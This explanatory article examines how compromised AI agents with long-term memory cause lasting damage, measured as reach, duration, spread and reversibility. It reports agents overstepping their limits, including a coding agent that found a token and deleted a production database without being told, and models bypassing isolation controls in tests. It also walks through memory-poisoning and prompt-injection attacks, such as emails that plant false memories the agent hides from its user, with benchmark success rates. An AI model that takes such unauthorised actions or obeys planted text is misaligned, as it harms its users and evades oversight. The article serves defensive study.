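# Limiting the damage when an AI agent with long-term memory is compromised

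## What is a persistent-memory agent, and what is its blast radius?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools, for example to search the web, run code, send messages or edit files. Developers have usually built agents to forget everything when a task ends. A persistent-memory agent keeps some information between tasks, such as notes about its user, credentials for the services it works with, routines that worked before and unfinished tasks. All of this is called persistent state, which means anything that outlasts a session and can affect the agent's later behaviour.

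An attacker who steers an agent without long-term memory loses control of it when the session ends. If the agent has saved some of the attacker's text to its memory, or the attacker has copied one of the agent's credentials, that control can last for weeks. The damage then depends on how much the agent can do in that time. Engineers call this potential damage the blast radius. Limiting it matters because nobody has a reliable way to stop the initial attack.

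### The model, the harness and the loop

On its own, a language model takes in text, produces text, and keeps nothing from one call to the next. The text it receives on a call makes up its context window, which has a maximum size. The model's behavior depends on what that window holds, which can include the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, emails the agent has just opened, and notes from last month.

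Ordinary software called the harness fills the model's context window. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) defines the harness as the layer that mediates between the model and its environment. It works in a loop, assembling the context and calling the model. If the model's output includes a request to use a tool, such as one that opens an email, the harness checks the request against its permission rules. If the rules allow it, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The loop ends when the task is complete or the harness reaches a limit on time or steps. A tool call can change files and processes on the local machine, or it can change somebody else's service across a network. *Planarian* (2026), a paper on managing agent state, counts both as part of the agent's environment, but repairing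 a local machine is very different from repairing somebody else's service.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a harness by its purpose of giving the model, at every step, everything useful for the task and nothing irrelevant or misleading. Attackers who target an agent's memory aim to make the harness give the model irrelevant or misleading information.

Only some parts of a harness restrain the model. A standing instruction such as "ask before paying anyone" is text that the model may or may not follow, whereas a permission rule that refuses payment calls works whatever the model outputs. Gertler and colleagues therefore distinguish instructions from permissions. They also distinguish permissions from sandboxing, which confines the agent's code to part of a machine, because an agent inside an intact sandbox can still delete the wrong thing in its own workspace.

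The same model can behave differently in different harnesses. On 50 programming tasks from SWE-Bench Mobile, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. Safety results also vary. In July 2026, OpenAI's models bypassed isolation controls during internal security tests. The company later reported that the models' measured tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold under the harness and instructions of a finished product. That figure is from preliminary experiments with a single evaluation, and Gertler and colleagues warn against treating it as a general multiplier. Still, it makes little sense to judge a model's safety without considering the system it runs in.

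### What outlasts the session

An agent's long-term memory consists of plain-text files, searchable notes and small databases. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives progress files and session summaries as examples. In a later session, the harness copies some of this memory into the context window, where it appears as text alongside the user's request.

An agent's memories are only part of what persists. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, June 2026), a survey of 435 works, sets three conditions for an agent of this type: it keeps the same identity across restarts, it owns durable state that it can change, and it can act on that state later. An agent that starts once a day and reads its notes qualifies, but running continuously is not enough if the agent erases its state after each request.

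The table follows their taxonomy, with examples from office life. A token is a digital credential that lets its holder call a service, and its scope is the set of actions and data it permits. A skill is a reusable package of instructions, often with code. Provenance is a record of where a piece of state came from and what has happened to it since.

| Kind of state | Everyday example | How it goes wrong |
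|---|---|---|
| Record of past events | The log of Tuesday's exchange with a supplier | It fills up with noise and private details |
| Facts | Priya does the company's accounts | The fact goes out of date |
| Preferences | The user likes a quick checkout | A taste for speed hardens into leave to skip confirmation |
| Skills | A saved routine for filing monthly expenses | The agent reuses it where it no longer fits |
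| Open tasks | A half-finished order that awaits a quote | The agent resumes an order that someone has cancelled |
| Shared memory | A team notebook that several colleagues' assistants read | One bad entry reaches everyone |
| Triggers | A reminder to chase timesheets every Friday | It fires after the reason for it has gone |
| Permissions | Standing consent to accept meeting invitations | Consent for one purpose stretches to another |
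| Credentials | The token that opens the user's mailbox | It outlives the consent behind it |
| Provenance and audit records | A note that a phone number came from an email signature | Summarizing strips out the source |
| Retention and recovery records | A rule to delete job applications after six months | Copies survive in summaries |

This scheme treats sent emails and completed payments separately, as external effects. These are changes outside the agent's own systems, and the agent's records can only refer to them. Research has covered the list unevenly. Of the 435 works, 160 deal with how state changes, 72 deal with what entitles that state to influence an action, and only 27 offer any way to roll it back.

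An agent without persistent memory is well behaved if its prompt is clean and its tool calls are authorized, because nothing from the past can influence it. Ding and colleagues point out that persistent state breaks this argument. A stored preference can fill in part of a tool call without anyone mentioning it, and an old summary can outweigh fresh evidence because the retrieval step ranks it higher. A filter on today's prompt will miss a problem that entered storage weeks ago.

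Memory lets an attacker work in stages instead of having to succeed within a single prompt, as Microsoft explained in a June 2026 account of memory security for its Copilot assistant. In Microsoft's hypothetical scenario, a user opens a shared document that contains hidden instructions, and the assistant takes no immediate action. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions. The assistant updates its memory with content the attacker chose, and the attacker starts to receive every change to the user's schedule. The scenario is simplified, but the case study behind it draws on vulnerabilities that outside researchers had reported to Microsoft. Putting attacker-chosen content into memory is called memory poisoning, and researchers have also tested it in experiments.

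An agent needs some lasting state, such as a mailbox token or a standing permission to pay, to be much use as an assistant. The prescriptions of Ding and colleagues apply to this state, even if most of what the agent stores is disposable. A wrong preference, for example, does little harm, and the user can overwrite it. Ding and colleagues exempt only state that is truly ephemeral.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

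Attackers usually compromise an agent through prompt injection, hiding instructions in content that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the application, and the model treats it as an instruction.

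SQL injection, the older attack in the title, makes a database run text from a web form as a command. Programmers can fix this flaw properly because a database engine can keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation. It predicts how a text continues, and the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV are all one text. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Training and filtering make it harder, but the more important safeguards are ordinary software that limits what the model can do after an injection succeeds.

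On this view, the better comparison is with the confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the original case. The timesharing company Tymshare let customers run a compiler that would write debugging output to any file they named. The company had also given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because it had permission to write to that directory.

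The code that wrote the output was correct when it was written. Hardy argued that the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and had no way to specify which one applied to a given write. The remedy was to pass capabilities instead of file names. A capability identifies a file and carries permission to write to it, so a customer could hand over only the access they already had.

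An agent that reads email is in much the same position as the compiler. Its authority comes from the user, but the text that steers it may come from anyone who knows the address. Hardy could repair the compiler, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable", so the designer has to assume that the agent will sometimes act on the wrong person's instructions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that the severity of an injection scales with the authority the agent has at that moment. Hidden text that is a nuisance in an agent that can only summarize could lose the user money if the agent can pay invoices.

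David C passes on a simple rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The rule is attractive for a single session, but memory makes it harder to apply because an entry from three weeks ago may not show which party it came from.

### Steering, theft and accident

Harm can come from an agent in three ways: an attacker steers it, an attacker steals its credentials, or it makes a damaging mistake without an attacker involved. People often confuse these cases, which need different remedies.

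A steered agent keeps its credentials and uses them, with full authorization, for the wrong person. Attackers are already trying to steer agents. In October, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda had found messages that target human readers and AI assistants at once. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, describes invoice-fraud emails that Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026, with bills of about $88,000 and instructions that a human reader could not see. Such text doesn't always come from fraudsters. Alibaba Cloud sent agents prompts that sought local data as part of its anti-abuse measures, and said it would stop, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). These reports don't establish how often agents comply.

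*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists token theft separately from the confused deputy. In token theft, the attacker copies a token from an agent or a tool and replays it from somewhere else, where the harness and its permission rules do not apply. Vercel (2026), a web-hosting company, disclosed an intrusion in April that involved a stolen token. In Trend Micro's timeline, an attacker used the token in March to enter an employee's Google Workspace account, then moved into Vercel's internal systems and began to list customers' environment variables, the settings in which developers often keep passwords and keys. Trend Micro marks those steps as confirmed and a later alleged sale of the data as unverified. Cleaning an agent's memory does not disable a copied token, so somebody has to revoke it.

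The best-known case of a plain mistake is also from April 2026, when a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which serves rental businesses. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found a Railway token on the user's machine and, without being told to, used it to delete a storage volume. The token covered the entire account, although Railway offered narrower ones. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the programming interface the agent used deleted the volume immediately. Rental firms lost access to customer records and bookings, and PocketOS's founder confirmed two days after the incident that the data had been recovered, according to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*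 (2026).

An attacker steering that agent, or a thief with a copy of the token, could have made the same call and deleted the same volume. So we can ask how much damage an agent could do without first settling how things might go wrong.

### Blast radius and its four measures

Jarmak's August 2026 monograph, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, starts from what appears to be the same deletion. It defines blast radius as the resources and effects within reach of one mistake or compromise before "a new authorization decision is required". The blast radius depends on everything the agent can do: the credentials it holds or can borrow, the files it can change, the networks and tools it can reach, and any other service that will carry out its requests. A prompt telling the agent to be careful changes its instructions but removes none of this access.

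Jarmak reports that the backups could not be recovered because the same credentials reached them. Railway later explained that the deletion made the backups look unavailable, but that it also keeps off-site copies and recovered the database. This is consistent with Jarmak's advice to store recovery copies where none of the agent's credentials can reach them. Jarmak acknowledges that the direct evidence for this advice is thin, with two practitioners' accounts and no controlled comparison.

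For an agent with persistent state, it helps to split blast radius into reach, duration, spread and reversibility, because a single figure would hide too much.

Reach is the set of things that the attacker can read, change or trigger through the agent. Counting only the tools named in the prompt will understate it. An agent that cannot delete a backup directly may be able to edit the policy that blocks deletion, find an administrator's token in a file, or ask a helper service with wider permissions to delete it. Read access matters too, because anything the agent can read may leak through its output.

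*Bounded Agents* (2026) gives reach a formal version, for agents that delegate work to sub-agents. For an agent p in such a chain, in slightly simplified notation:

BR(p) = R(S(p)) ∩ { r : blast(r) ≤ ceiling(p) − used(p) }

Here S(p) is the scope that p holds, and R(S(p)) is the set of resources that scope opens. Each resource r has a damage rating, blast(r), between 0 and 1, which the infrastructure assigns at deployment. The agent can access r only if blast(r) is no more than its remaining damage budget, which is the ceiling minus the amount already used. If every sub-agent receives a scope and a remaining budget no larger than its parent's, its blast radius is a subset of its parent's, and by induction this holds at every level below. An attacker who takes over a sub-agent gets at most what that sub-agent could reach. This guarantee can be no better than the ratings, and it covers only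 authority passed down the chain. Memory can also carry influence up the chain. If a sub-agent writes a poisoned note that its parent later reads, the attacker has a route to the parent's larger set of resources.

Duration is how long the attacker can keep using the compromise, from the first foothold until someone closes the last one. Dwell time is the part before anyone discovers it. It can be long because a misbehaving agent often still finishes its work. Jarmak cites a 2026 benchmark in which Zhou and colleagues planted risks in 328 workspace tasks and ran 20 combinations of harness and model, for 6,560 trials in all. In about 66% of the runs, the agent completed the task but acted unsafely. That rate applies to those set-ups, not to agents in everyday use, but the results show that a finished task is poor evidence that an agent is behaving safely. Standing permissions also extend duration.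 If a user's consent from the spring is still in force in the autumn, no new authorization decision comes due, so Jarmak's boundary is never reached.

Spread is the number of other users and agents the compromise affects, such as colleagues whose assistants read the same notebook. It is separate from reach because each new agent has its own credentials.

Reversibility is how much of the damage the owner can undo. A harness can restore files and memory from a checkpoint (a saved copy of an earlier state) if one exists. It cannot unsend an email, and recovering a payment usually requires the recipient's cooperation.

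The four can vary independently. In the PocketOS case, the reach was very wide, the deletion took nine seconds, and the data came back within days, though the outage had already happened. A poisoned preference for one supplier might have very little reach but last a year.

### An office assistant, from day 0 to day 45

A hypothetical example helps explain the measures. A small company gives its office manager an AI assistant that reads the manager's incoming email, edits the company's code repository and can request payments from the finance department. The assistant uses three integrations (standing connections to outside services), and the harness holds a token for each. It has one memory for all its work and a folder of skills, some installed by the manager and some written by the assistant.

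On day 0, an email with hidden instructions arrives from outside the company. The assistant reads it while sorting the inbox and stores part of the attacker's text in memory. The session closes with no visible sign of the attack.

On day 20 the manager makes a routine, legitimate request. The harness retrieves the stored entry along with other notes, and the assistant acts on that entry.

On day 45 an employee notices a problem and traces it to the assistant. The dwell time is 45 days, and for the last 25 of them the attacker's text has influenced what the assistant does.

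## How does long-term memory make a single attack last?

In the office example, four steps connect the attacker's email on day 0 with what the assistant does on day 20. The agent or its harness writes part of the email to memory, the memory system stores it (often after rewriting it), the harness retrieves the entry for a later task, and the model acts on it. The attacker only has to send the email, and every later session is another chance for the entry to take effect.

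### From the inbox to a later session

An agent may write to memory because an email asks it to, but it can also happen less obviously. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes a study that identified four ways memory gets written: the agent saves a note explicitly, a standing instruction tells it to record useful things, the harness compresses a long conversation into a summary, or the agent turns past experience into a procedure. A permission check on the agent's "save" tool would cover explicit notes but might miss a summary that the harness writes by itself.

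An attacker may be able to change an agent's later decisions even if everything in its memory is true. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, October 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, and did this using only genuine records of successful tasks, by altering which records the agent kept or the order in which it merged them into memory. The researchers controlled those conditions, so the result doesn't show that an outsider could do the same by email. But a filter that looks for false statements would find nothing wrong with such records.

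Some memory systems keep text word for word. Others keep a summary or a list of facts, which can make an attack fail by leaving out the part it depends on. Rewriting can also help the attacker by removing a reason for doubt. For example, "An unknown sender claims that the supplier has moved" may become "the supplier has moved".

The harness retrieves memories either by loading certain files in every session or by searching for entries that resemble the current request. An entry found only by search may go unused for weeks until the user raises a related subject.

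When an agent acts on a poisoned entry, it may store a record of what it did, which can start the cycle again. In November 2026, *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues) traced such copies through five memory systems. With one of them, A-Mem, and attack text tuned to it, about 63% of the sessions that retrieved poisoned material retrieved at least one entry that the system had created or altered after the original attack. Deleting the day-0 entry on day 45 may therefore leave its copies in place. An agent can also relapse after a user corrects it in conversation.

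### What a success rate counts

Researchers can report how often one step of an attack succeeds once the earlier steps have succeeded, or how often the whole attack succeeds from the start. The two figures can differ greatly.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested six models with documents designed to plant a false memory about the user. In their headline result, poisoned memories caused the attacker's intended actions in 60–89% of evaluations, counting only cases in which the agent had already stored the memory and the harness had already retrieved it. The end-to-end rate, which starts from the document, was between 3.0% and 66.0% when the later request was on a related subject.

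The attack got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to store a memory meant to influence its actions in only 6.5% of attempts. For related requests, the harness retrieved such a memory 94% of the time, and the model acted on a retrieved memory 60% of the time. Multiplying the three rates gives an overall success rate of less than 4%.

Memories meant to influence what the assistant says, such as a false preference for a brand, had higher end-to-end success rates, at 41.0–73.9% for related requests. No end-to-end rate exceeded 5% for unrelated requests, so most poisoned entries have little effect until a related subject comes up.

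An end-to-end rate is the better guide to how likely one document is to cause harm. The conditional rate also matters for limiting the damage, because it measures how likely an entry is to cause harm if it is already in the store undetected.

Papers don't always make clear whether a success rate covers all attempts or only those in which the malicious rule was stored. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, September 2026) tested attacks on two harnesses, OpenClaw and Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3-Max models. In Claude Code, the agents stored the malicious rule in 66.9% of attempts on average and leaked private information in 81.7% of later-session trials. The second rate is higher than the first, so it appears to count only trials in which the rule was already in memory. If so, about 55% of all attempts led to a leak. The same calculation for OpenClaw gives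 a little over 40%. The Claude Code results don't show how Anthropic's own models would behave, because the researchers did not test them.

### WhisperBench and MemGhost

The fullest test of the whole chain is WhisperBench, a benchmark of 108 cases from *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026). In each case, a real mail server delivers an inbox of harmless messages plus one email from the attacker, and the agent reads them with an ordinary email skill. The attacker wants the agent to remember a particular false fact or preference. A natural question in a new session then tests whether the memory has changed what the agent does. The attack must work and go unnoticed. The possible harms cover health and safety, money, the accuracy of information, cybersecurity and disrupted work.

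An attack succeeds only if it meets three conditions:

- The agent stores the false memory.
- Its visible reply gives the user no sign of this.
- The memory later changes the agent's behavior in the way the attacker intended.

The attacker can send only one email and gets no feedback from the victim's agent. Zhang and colleagues built MemGhost, a small language model that writes these emails, and trained it against an imitation agent on their own machines. They used 52 of the cases for training and held back the other 56 for testing. The two main targets were OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent running GPT-5.4, and an agent that the researchers built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK and ran with Sonnet 4.6. When the agents checked the inbox on a schedule with no user present, MemGhost succeeded in 49 of the 56 held-out cases on OpenClaw (87.5%) and 40 on the Claude agent (71.4%).

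The table adds two other set-ups and shows what happened when a user was present. Hermes is another open-source personal agent.

| Agent and model | Scheduled run, no user present | User present | User present and asking what the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% | 23.2% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% | 19.6% |
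| Hermes, GPT-5.4 | 82.1% | 51.8% | 3.6% |

The last column shows the most encouraging result in the study. The user added a request for the agent to report what it had checked and what actions it had taken, which exposed the attack more than it prevented it. OpenClaw still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so the user would have to read the report, recognize the problem and remove the entry. Scheduled runs lack even this check because no user is there to ask for a report.

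Three purpose-built defenses did poorly. DataSentinel, which checks incoming text for injections, missed 91.6% of the attack emails. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside content, still stored the false memory in 49.1% of cases. That figure works out to 53 of 108, so the test seems to include the cases MemGhost trained on, which would favor the attack. AgentDoG, which audits the full log of an agent's run, missed 93.5% of attacks on OpenClaw and 40.4% on the Claude agent.

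The main success rates are probably higher than an arbitrary false memory would achieve. Zhang and colleagues started with 200 candidate cases, planted each false memory directly in OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and kept only the 108 that produced the intended harm. This is a sensible way to study delivery, but the rates apply to memories already known to work on one of the target models. The tests also begin with the email in the inbox, past any spam filter.

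The attack also took some skill. Five simpler kinds of handwritten attack email never succeeded from end to end against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6. An office that sees only crude attempts might conclude that its agent is safe, even though emails from a trained generator would get through.

### Files, searchable text and extracted facts

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tests GhostWriter, another attack by email and calendar invitation, on five memory designs, each with four mostly small models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across 16 scenarios, the agents stored the attack about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time. The 60% isn't directly comparable with MemGhost's 87.5%. GhostWriter didn't have to stay hidden from the user, and Torres and colleagues describe activation as measured after retrieval, so the 60% may count only cases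 where the agent had retrieved the attack from memory.

The only designs that sometimes failed to store the attack were the two that rewrite what they receive.

Plain text files are the easiest form of memory for a person to read and correct. But the harness loads some of them in every session, so a false line in one of those files can influence any task, even if no search retrieves it.

A searchable store of past text keeps nearly everything, including any text an attacker planted. The agent retrieves an entry when it resembles the current request, which limits the attack's effect on unrelated work. An attacker who can guess what the user often asks for can word the planted text to resemble those requests so that the agent retrieves it.

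In the third approach, a model reads each session and extracts facts worth keeping. The model may drop the attack if the attack looks irrelevant. Otherwise, it saves the attack as a short statement that looks like the other facts in memory.

Yang and colleagues tested five systems with a newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna. The figures below come from runs that started with an empty memory and stayed within one kind of work, such as banking or travel. The researchers did not tune the attack text in these runs to each system.

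| Memory system | What it keeps | Attack stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | Linked notes on past sessions | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% |
| Memora | Facts linked to the original episodes | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% |
| Letta | Layers, with a core that is always in context | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% |
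| Graphiti | Full episodes, searched as relations between things | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% |

Mem0 and Graphiti resist these attacks best. Mem0's extraction step often loses the attack before storage. Graphiti stores the attack but returns brief statements of how things are related, which often omit the attacker's instruction. Neither is designed as a security control, and the protection is unreliable. When Yang and colleagues tuned the attack text to each system, the share of later tasks affected rose to 21.0% for Mem0, 46.3% for Letta, and only 9.3% for Graphiti. Extraction barely weakened the MemGhost attack, which succeeded in 85.7% of scheduled runs on OpenClaw after Zhang and colleagues replaced the agent's memory files with Mem0.

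Which model extracts the memories may matter as much as how the memory system is designed. Pulipaka and colleagues replayed the same conversations through five small models acting as memory managers. Claude Haiku 4.5 stored the attacker's memory in 24.3% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 63.8%. The manager saw only the user's question and the assistant's reply, not the poisoned document, so the attack could reach memory only through the reply.

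In longer runs of up to 60 sessions that mixed several kinds of work, the attack's effect faded over time in four of the five systems. In the fifth, Letta, the attack continued to affect around 15% of tasks, probably because the poisoned text had reached the core memory, which the harness loads every time.

Filters also missed many of the GhostWriter emails. Torres and colleagues found that DataFilter, a model trained to detect injections, caught none of them. GPT-5.4-mini, when prompted to look for injections, caught 85% of the emails that gave orders but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests. Their own defense, AM-Sentry, checks entries when the agent saves them and again when it retrieves them, and considers who supplied the information. Its strictest version cut attack success to below 12% on average for three of the models and to 20% for Llama 3.1 8B, but made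 the agents slightly less useful.

Torres and colleagues did not test AM-Sentry against an attacker who knows about it, and that knowledge can make an attack much more effective. In *Hidden in Memory*, an optimized warning in the standing instructions reduced storage of conversational memories on Kimi-K2.6 to 6.2%, but storage rose to 64.6% after the researchers rebuilt the attack with knowledge of the warning. With the same defense, storage stayed at zero on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

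### Does an agent trust its memory more than the email?

A model is probably more likely to follow an attacker's instruction from memory than from an email. An email reaches the model as tool output, with a sender's name on it, and developers train models to distrust instructions in tool output. The harness presents a memory as established knowledge, next to the user's real preferences and often with no record of its source. In OpenClaw, the same files can hold the user's profile, the agent's standing instructions and the attacker's addition.

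Zhang and colleagues' results for Sonnet 4.6 fit this account. In scheduled runs, the model stored the false memory from the email in 41 of the 56 test cases, and in 40 of those 41 the memory later changed its behavior as the attacker intended. The model therefore resisted the email in some cases but almost never resisted its own notes, although the selection of cases makes the second figure look worse than it otherwise might.

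The evidence from GPT-5.6-Luna is more mixed. In the *MemoryDojo* runs with untuned attack text, the agent followed the attack in 21–25% of the sessions where it first met the text and in 14–24% of the later sessions that retrieved it, so it was no more likely to follow the text when it came from memory. With tuned text, the agent followed the attack in 4–26% of first-contact sessions and 29–64% of later sessions that retrieved it. Because the tuning targeted later sessions, this isn't a clean test of whether the agent trusts its memory more than new text, but it does show that an attacker can write text that works better as a memory than as a message.

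Whether an attack leaks more or less in later sessions also depends on the harness. Huang and colleagues found that Qwen3-Max in Claude Code leaked information in 6.4% of trials in the session where it read the attack, and in 70.0% of trials in a later session. In OpenClaw, the same model's leak rate fell from 43.3% to 30.8%.

The extra trust that agents place in their memories is common but not inevitable, and it depends partly on how a system presents those memories. Among the designs that Torres and colleagues tested, agents using ExpeL were the least likely to act on a poisoned entry, with rates of 28–63%. ExpeL stores memories as examples of how earlier tasks went, and the researchers think this is why the models treat them as less authoritative than facts. But an ordinary prompt injection, which isn't designed to last beyond the session, worked on ExpeL 92% of the time and almost never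 on most of the other designs.

### Do older records crowd out the attack?

Several alarming results come from tests on agents whose memory was empty before the attack, unlike the memory of an assistant that someone has used for a year. The best evidence that starting with an empty memory exaggerates the danger concerns MINJA, an attack on agents that several people share. The attacker is an ordinary user who plants misleading records by asking the agent carefully chosen questions. In the original paper's tests, MINJA stored its records more than 95% of the time and succeeded in over 70% of attacks on most datasets.

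Sunil, Sinha and colleagues repeated MINJA on an agent that answers hospital staff's questions about health records (*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, January 2026). The attack tries to make the agent look up the wrong patient. When the agent's memory was empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. With six legitimate records in memory, two of them about the patient in question, the rates fell to 6.67% and 0%. The researchers conclude that the attack would be much harder on real hospital systems, which hold far more records.

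This is a large effect from a small change, but it makes sense because the agent retrieved only the three records whose wording was closest to the question, and genuine records took places that the attacker's would have filled. However, the experiment used one pair of patients and two small, older models. When the agent retrieved ten records instead of three, the attack's success rate rose back to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama. The Llama agent also kept accepting nearly all of the planted records, so they stayed in memory even when legitimate records stopped them from taking effect.

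Later studies suggest that existing memories only partly protect an agent. In most of *Hidden in Memory*'s tests, they did little to stop planted memories from being stored. When GPT-5.4 managed its own memory, it stored planted conversational memories 38.8% of the time without earlier memories and 39.7% with them, pooled over several attacks and defenses. GhostWriter reports an average activation rate of about 60% in agents that had already processed a simulated five-day work week. In Trojan Hippo, planted entries could still activate after 100 harmless sessions.

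*MemoryDojo* gives the clearest evidence because it counts both tasks and whole runs. Yang and colleagues filled each system's memory with around 50 harmless sessions, introduced the attack, and continued with ordinary work. The attack affected between 0% and 5.3% of later tasks, depending on the memory system, and retrieval fell in all five systems compared with runs without that history. Letta dropped to zero, perhaps because the existing material kept the attack out of its core memory. In Memora, however, 45% of runs contained at least one affected task.

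A low rate per task can produce a high rate per run because the entry keeps getting new chances. If each task has an independent probability p of triggering the attack, the chance of at least one success in n tasks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The runs averaged about 21 tasks after the attack, so with p at 5.3%, the formula gives roughly 68%. The observed 45% is lower, probably because successes clustered in some runs and the runs varied in length, but it is still more than eight times the rate per task.

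Tests on an empty memory can therefore overstate how often a poisoned entry takes effect, as the critics say, but a long history does not by itself make an agent safe. Its protection depends largely on whether it covers the same subject as the poisoned entry. Years of records about an established supplier may outweigh one false entry, but the agent has no such records for a new supplier.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

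Commercial assistants will store this kind of memory. Pulipaka and colleagues manually tried a sample of their successful attacks on the public web versions of three assistants. ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 and Claude with Sonnet 4.6 each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi-K2.6 in 22. Because the sample contained only attacks that had already worked, the rates are weak evidence of how vulnerable these products are in general. The researchers planted these memories in their own tests, so no member of the public was harmed.

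Companies have tried this on real users. In February, Microsoft (2026) described the practice, which it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. A company's website offers a "Summarize with AI" button whose link contains a hidden instruction for the visitor's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, and noted that tools for making them were freely available.

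The link contains the instruction as part of a ready-made prompt, so the instruction can look like the user's own request. A memory system that treats user input as trusted and website content as untrusted could misclassify the instruction and record the wrong source when first saving it.

Microsoft's count is good evidence that businesses see commercial value in lasting influence over an assistant and can attempt it without a specialist. But the count covers only attempts, so it doesn't show how many assistants stored the instructions, how many recommendations changed as a result, or whether anyone lost money.

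## What do stored credentials and connected tools put within an attacker's reach?

A poisoned memory can change what an agent tries to do, but the agent's credentials determine what it can do.

### Consent, access tokens and refresh tokens

When the manager in the office example connects the assistant to the company's email, the email service shows a consent screen listing the access the assistant requests. If the manager agrees, the service issues an access token. The harness attaches this token to every request, and the service checks that the token is valid and that its scope covers the request. Most large services use a standard called OAuth for this process. With OAuth, the manager doesn't have to share a password, and the service can let an application read messages without letting it send any.

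Access tokens often expire within about an hour. To avoid asking the user for consent each time, the service can also issue a refresh token, which the application exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. A refresh token can last for months, or until someone revokes it, so an attacker who copies one may be able to keep obtaining access tokens long after a stolen access token would have expired. Many services require the application to prove its identity before they accept a refresh token, but an attacker who has broken into the application's servers may also find the credentials it uses to do this.

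Some integrations use an API key instead, a fixed string that typically works until somebody cancels it.

According to Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026), OAuth tokens attract thieves because they work without the user's password, keep working after the password changes, and often have a broad scope, and because companies rarely review them after the first approval. A manager who suspects a break-in and changes the email password may therefore leave the attacker's access intact. A refresh token can also delay the next authorization decision for a long time, which prolongs a compromise.

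An agent's reach can also include credentials that nobody meant to give it. According to Docker, which sells software for isolating programs, a coding agent normally runs with its user's file permissions, so it can open any password file that the user can. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database found its token on the user's machine. AI tools also store credentials themselves. Netwrix's *Your AI coding assistant is leaking secrets* (2026) examined 14 popular tools and found that many keep credentials as plain text in predictable places. Netwrix sells security products too, but anyone with one of these tools can check where it keeps its credentials.

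### How one secret becomes many copies

Users and developers often bypass the consent screen and paste a key into a chat or a settings file. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes what can happen next as a chain of five stages. (The "tokens" in the title are the units of text that a model processes.) The table applies this chain to the office assistant.

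| Stage | What happens | Office example |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | A reusable secret enters a message, prompt, file or tool setting | The manager pastes the payment system's key into the chat |
| Propagation | Other systems copy it | The harness logs the chat, and the assistant saves the key in its notes |
| Trigger | An injected instruction, a malicious tool response or a model's mistake leads to disclosure or misuse | A hidden instruction in an email leads the assistant to use the key |
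| Execution | The service accepts the credential | The payment system processes the request |
| Persistence | Someone uses the credential outside the agent | A thief with a copy makes more requests weeks later |

Agents differ most from older software in the propagation stage. A conventional program can confine a secret to one store and a few trusted processes, but an agent's harness may copy it into the context window, the conversation history, execution logs, long-term memory, code the agent writes, and error messages. Several of these are designed to retain text and make it easy to find, so they are poor places for a password.

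Deleting the original message that contained a leaked secret leaves the other copies in place, as with a poisoned memory. But the owner can rotate the secret, which means replacing it and having the service reject the old one. This makes every copy useless at once, including copies nobody has found. There is no equivalent way to disable every copy of a false statement about a supplier.

Kenney and colleagues argue that designers can eliminate the first two stages by keeping secrets out of everything the model and its code can see, for instance with a vault that adds the credential to a request after it leaves the agent. The execution stage remains, because an agent that never sees the key can still request a harmful action that the key permits. The researchers work for a company that makes such a vault, so their emphasis on this limit makes them more credible. Their chain organizes the problem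 but doesn't show how often a pasted key leads to theft.

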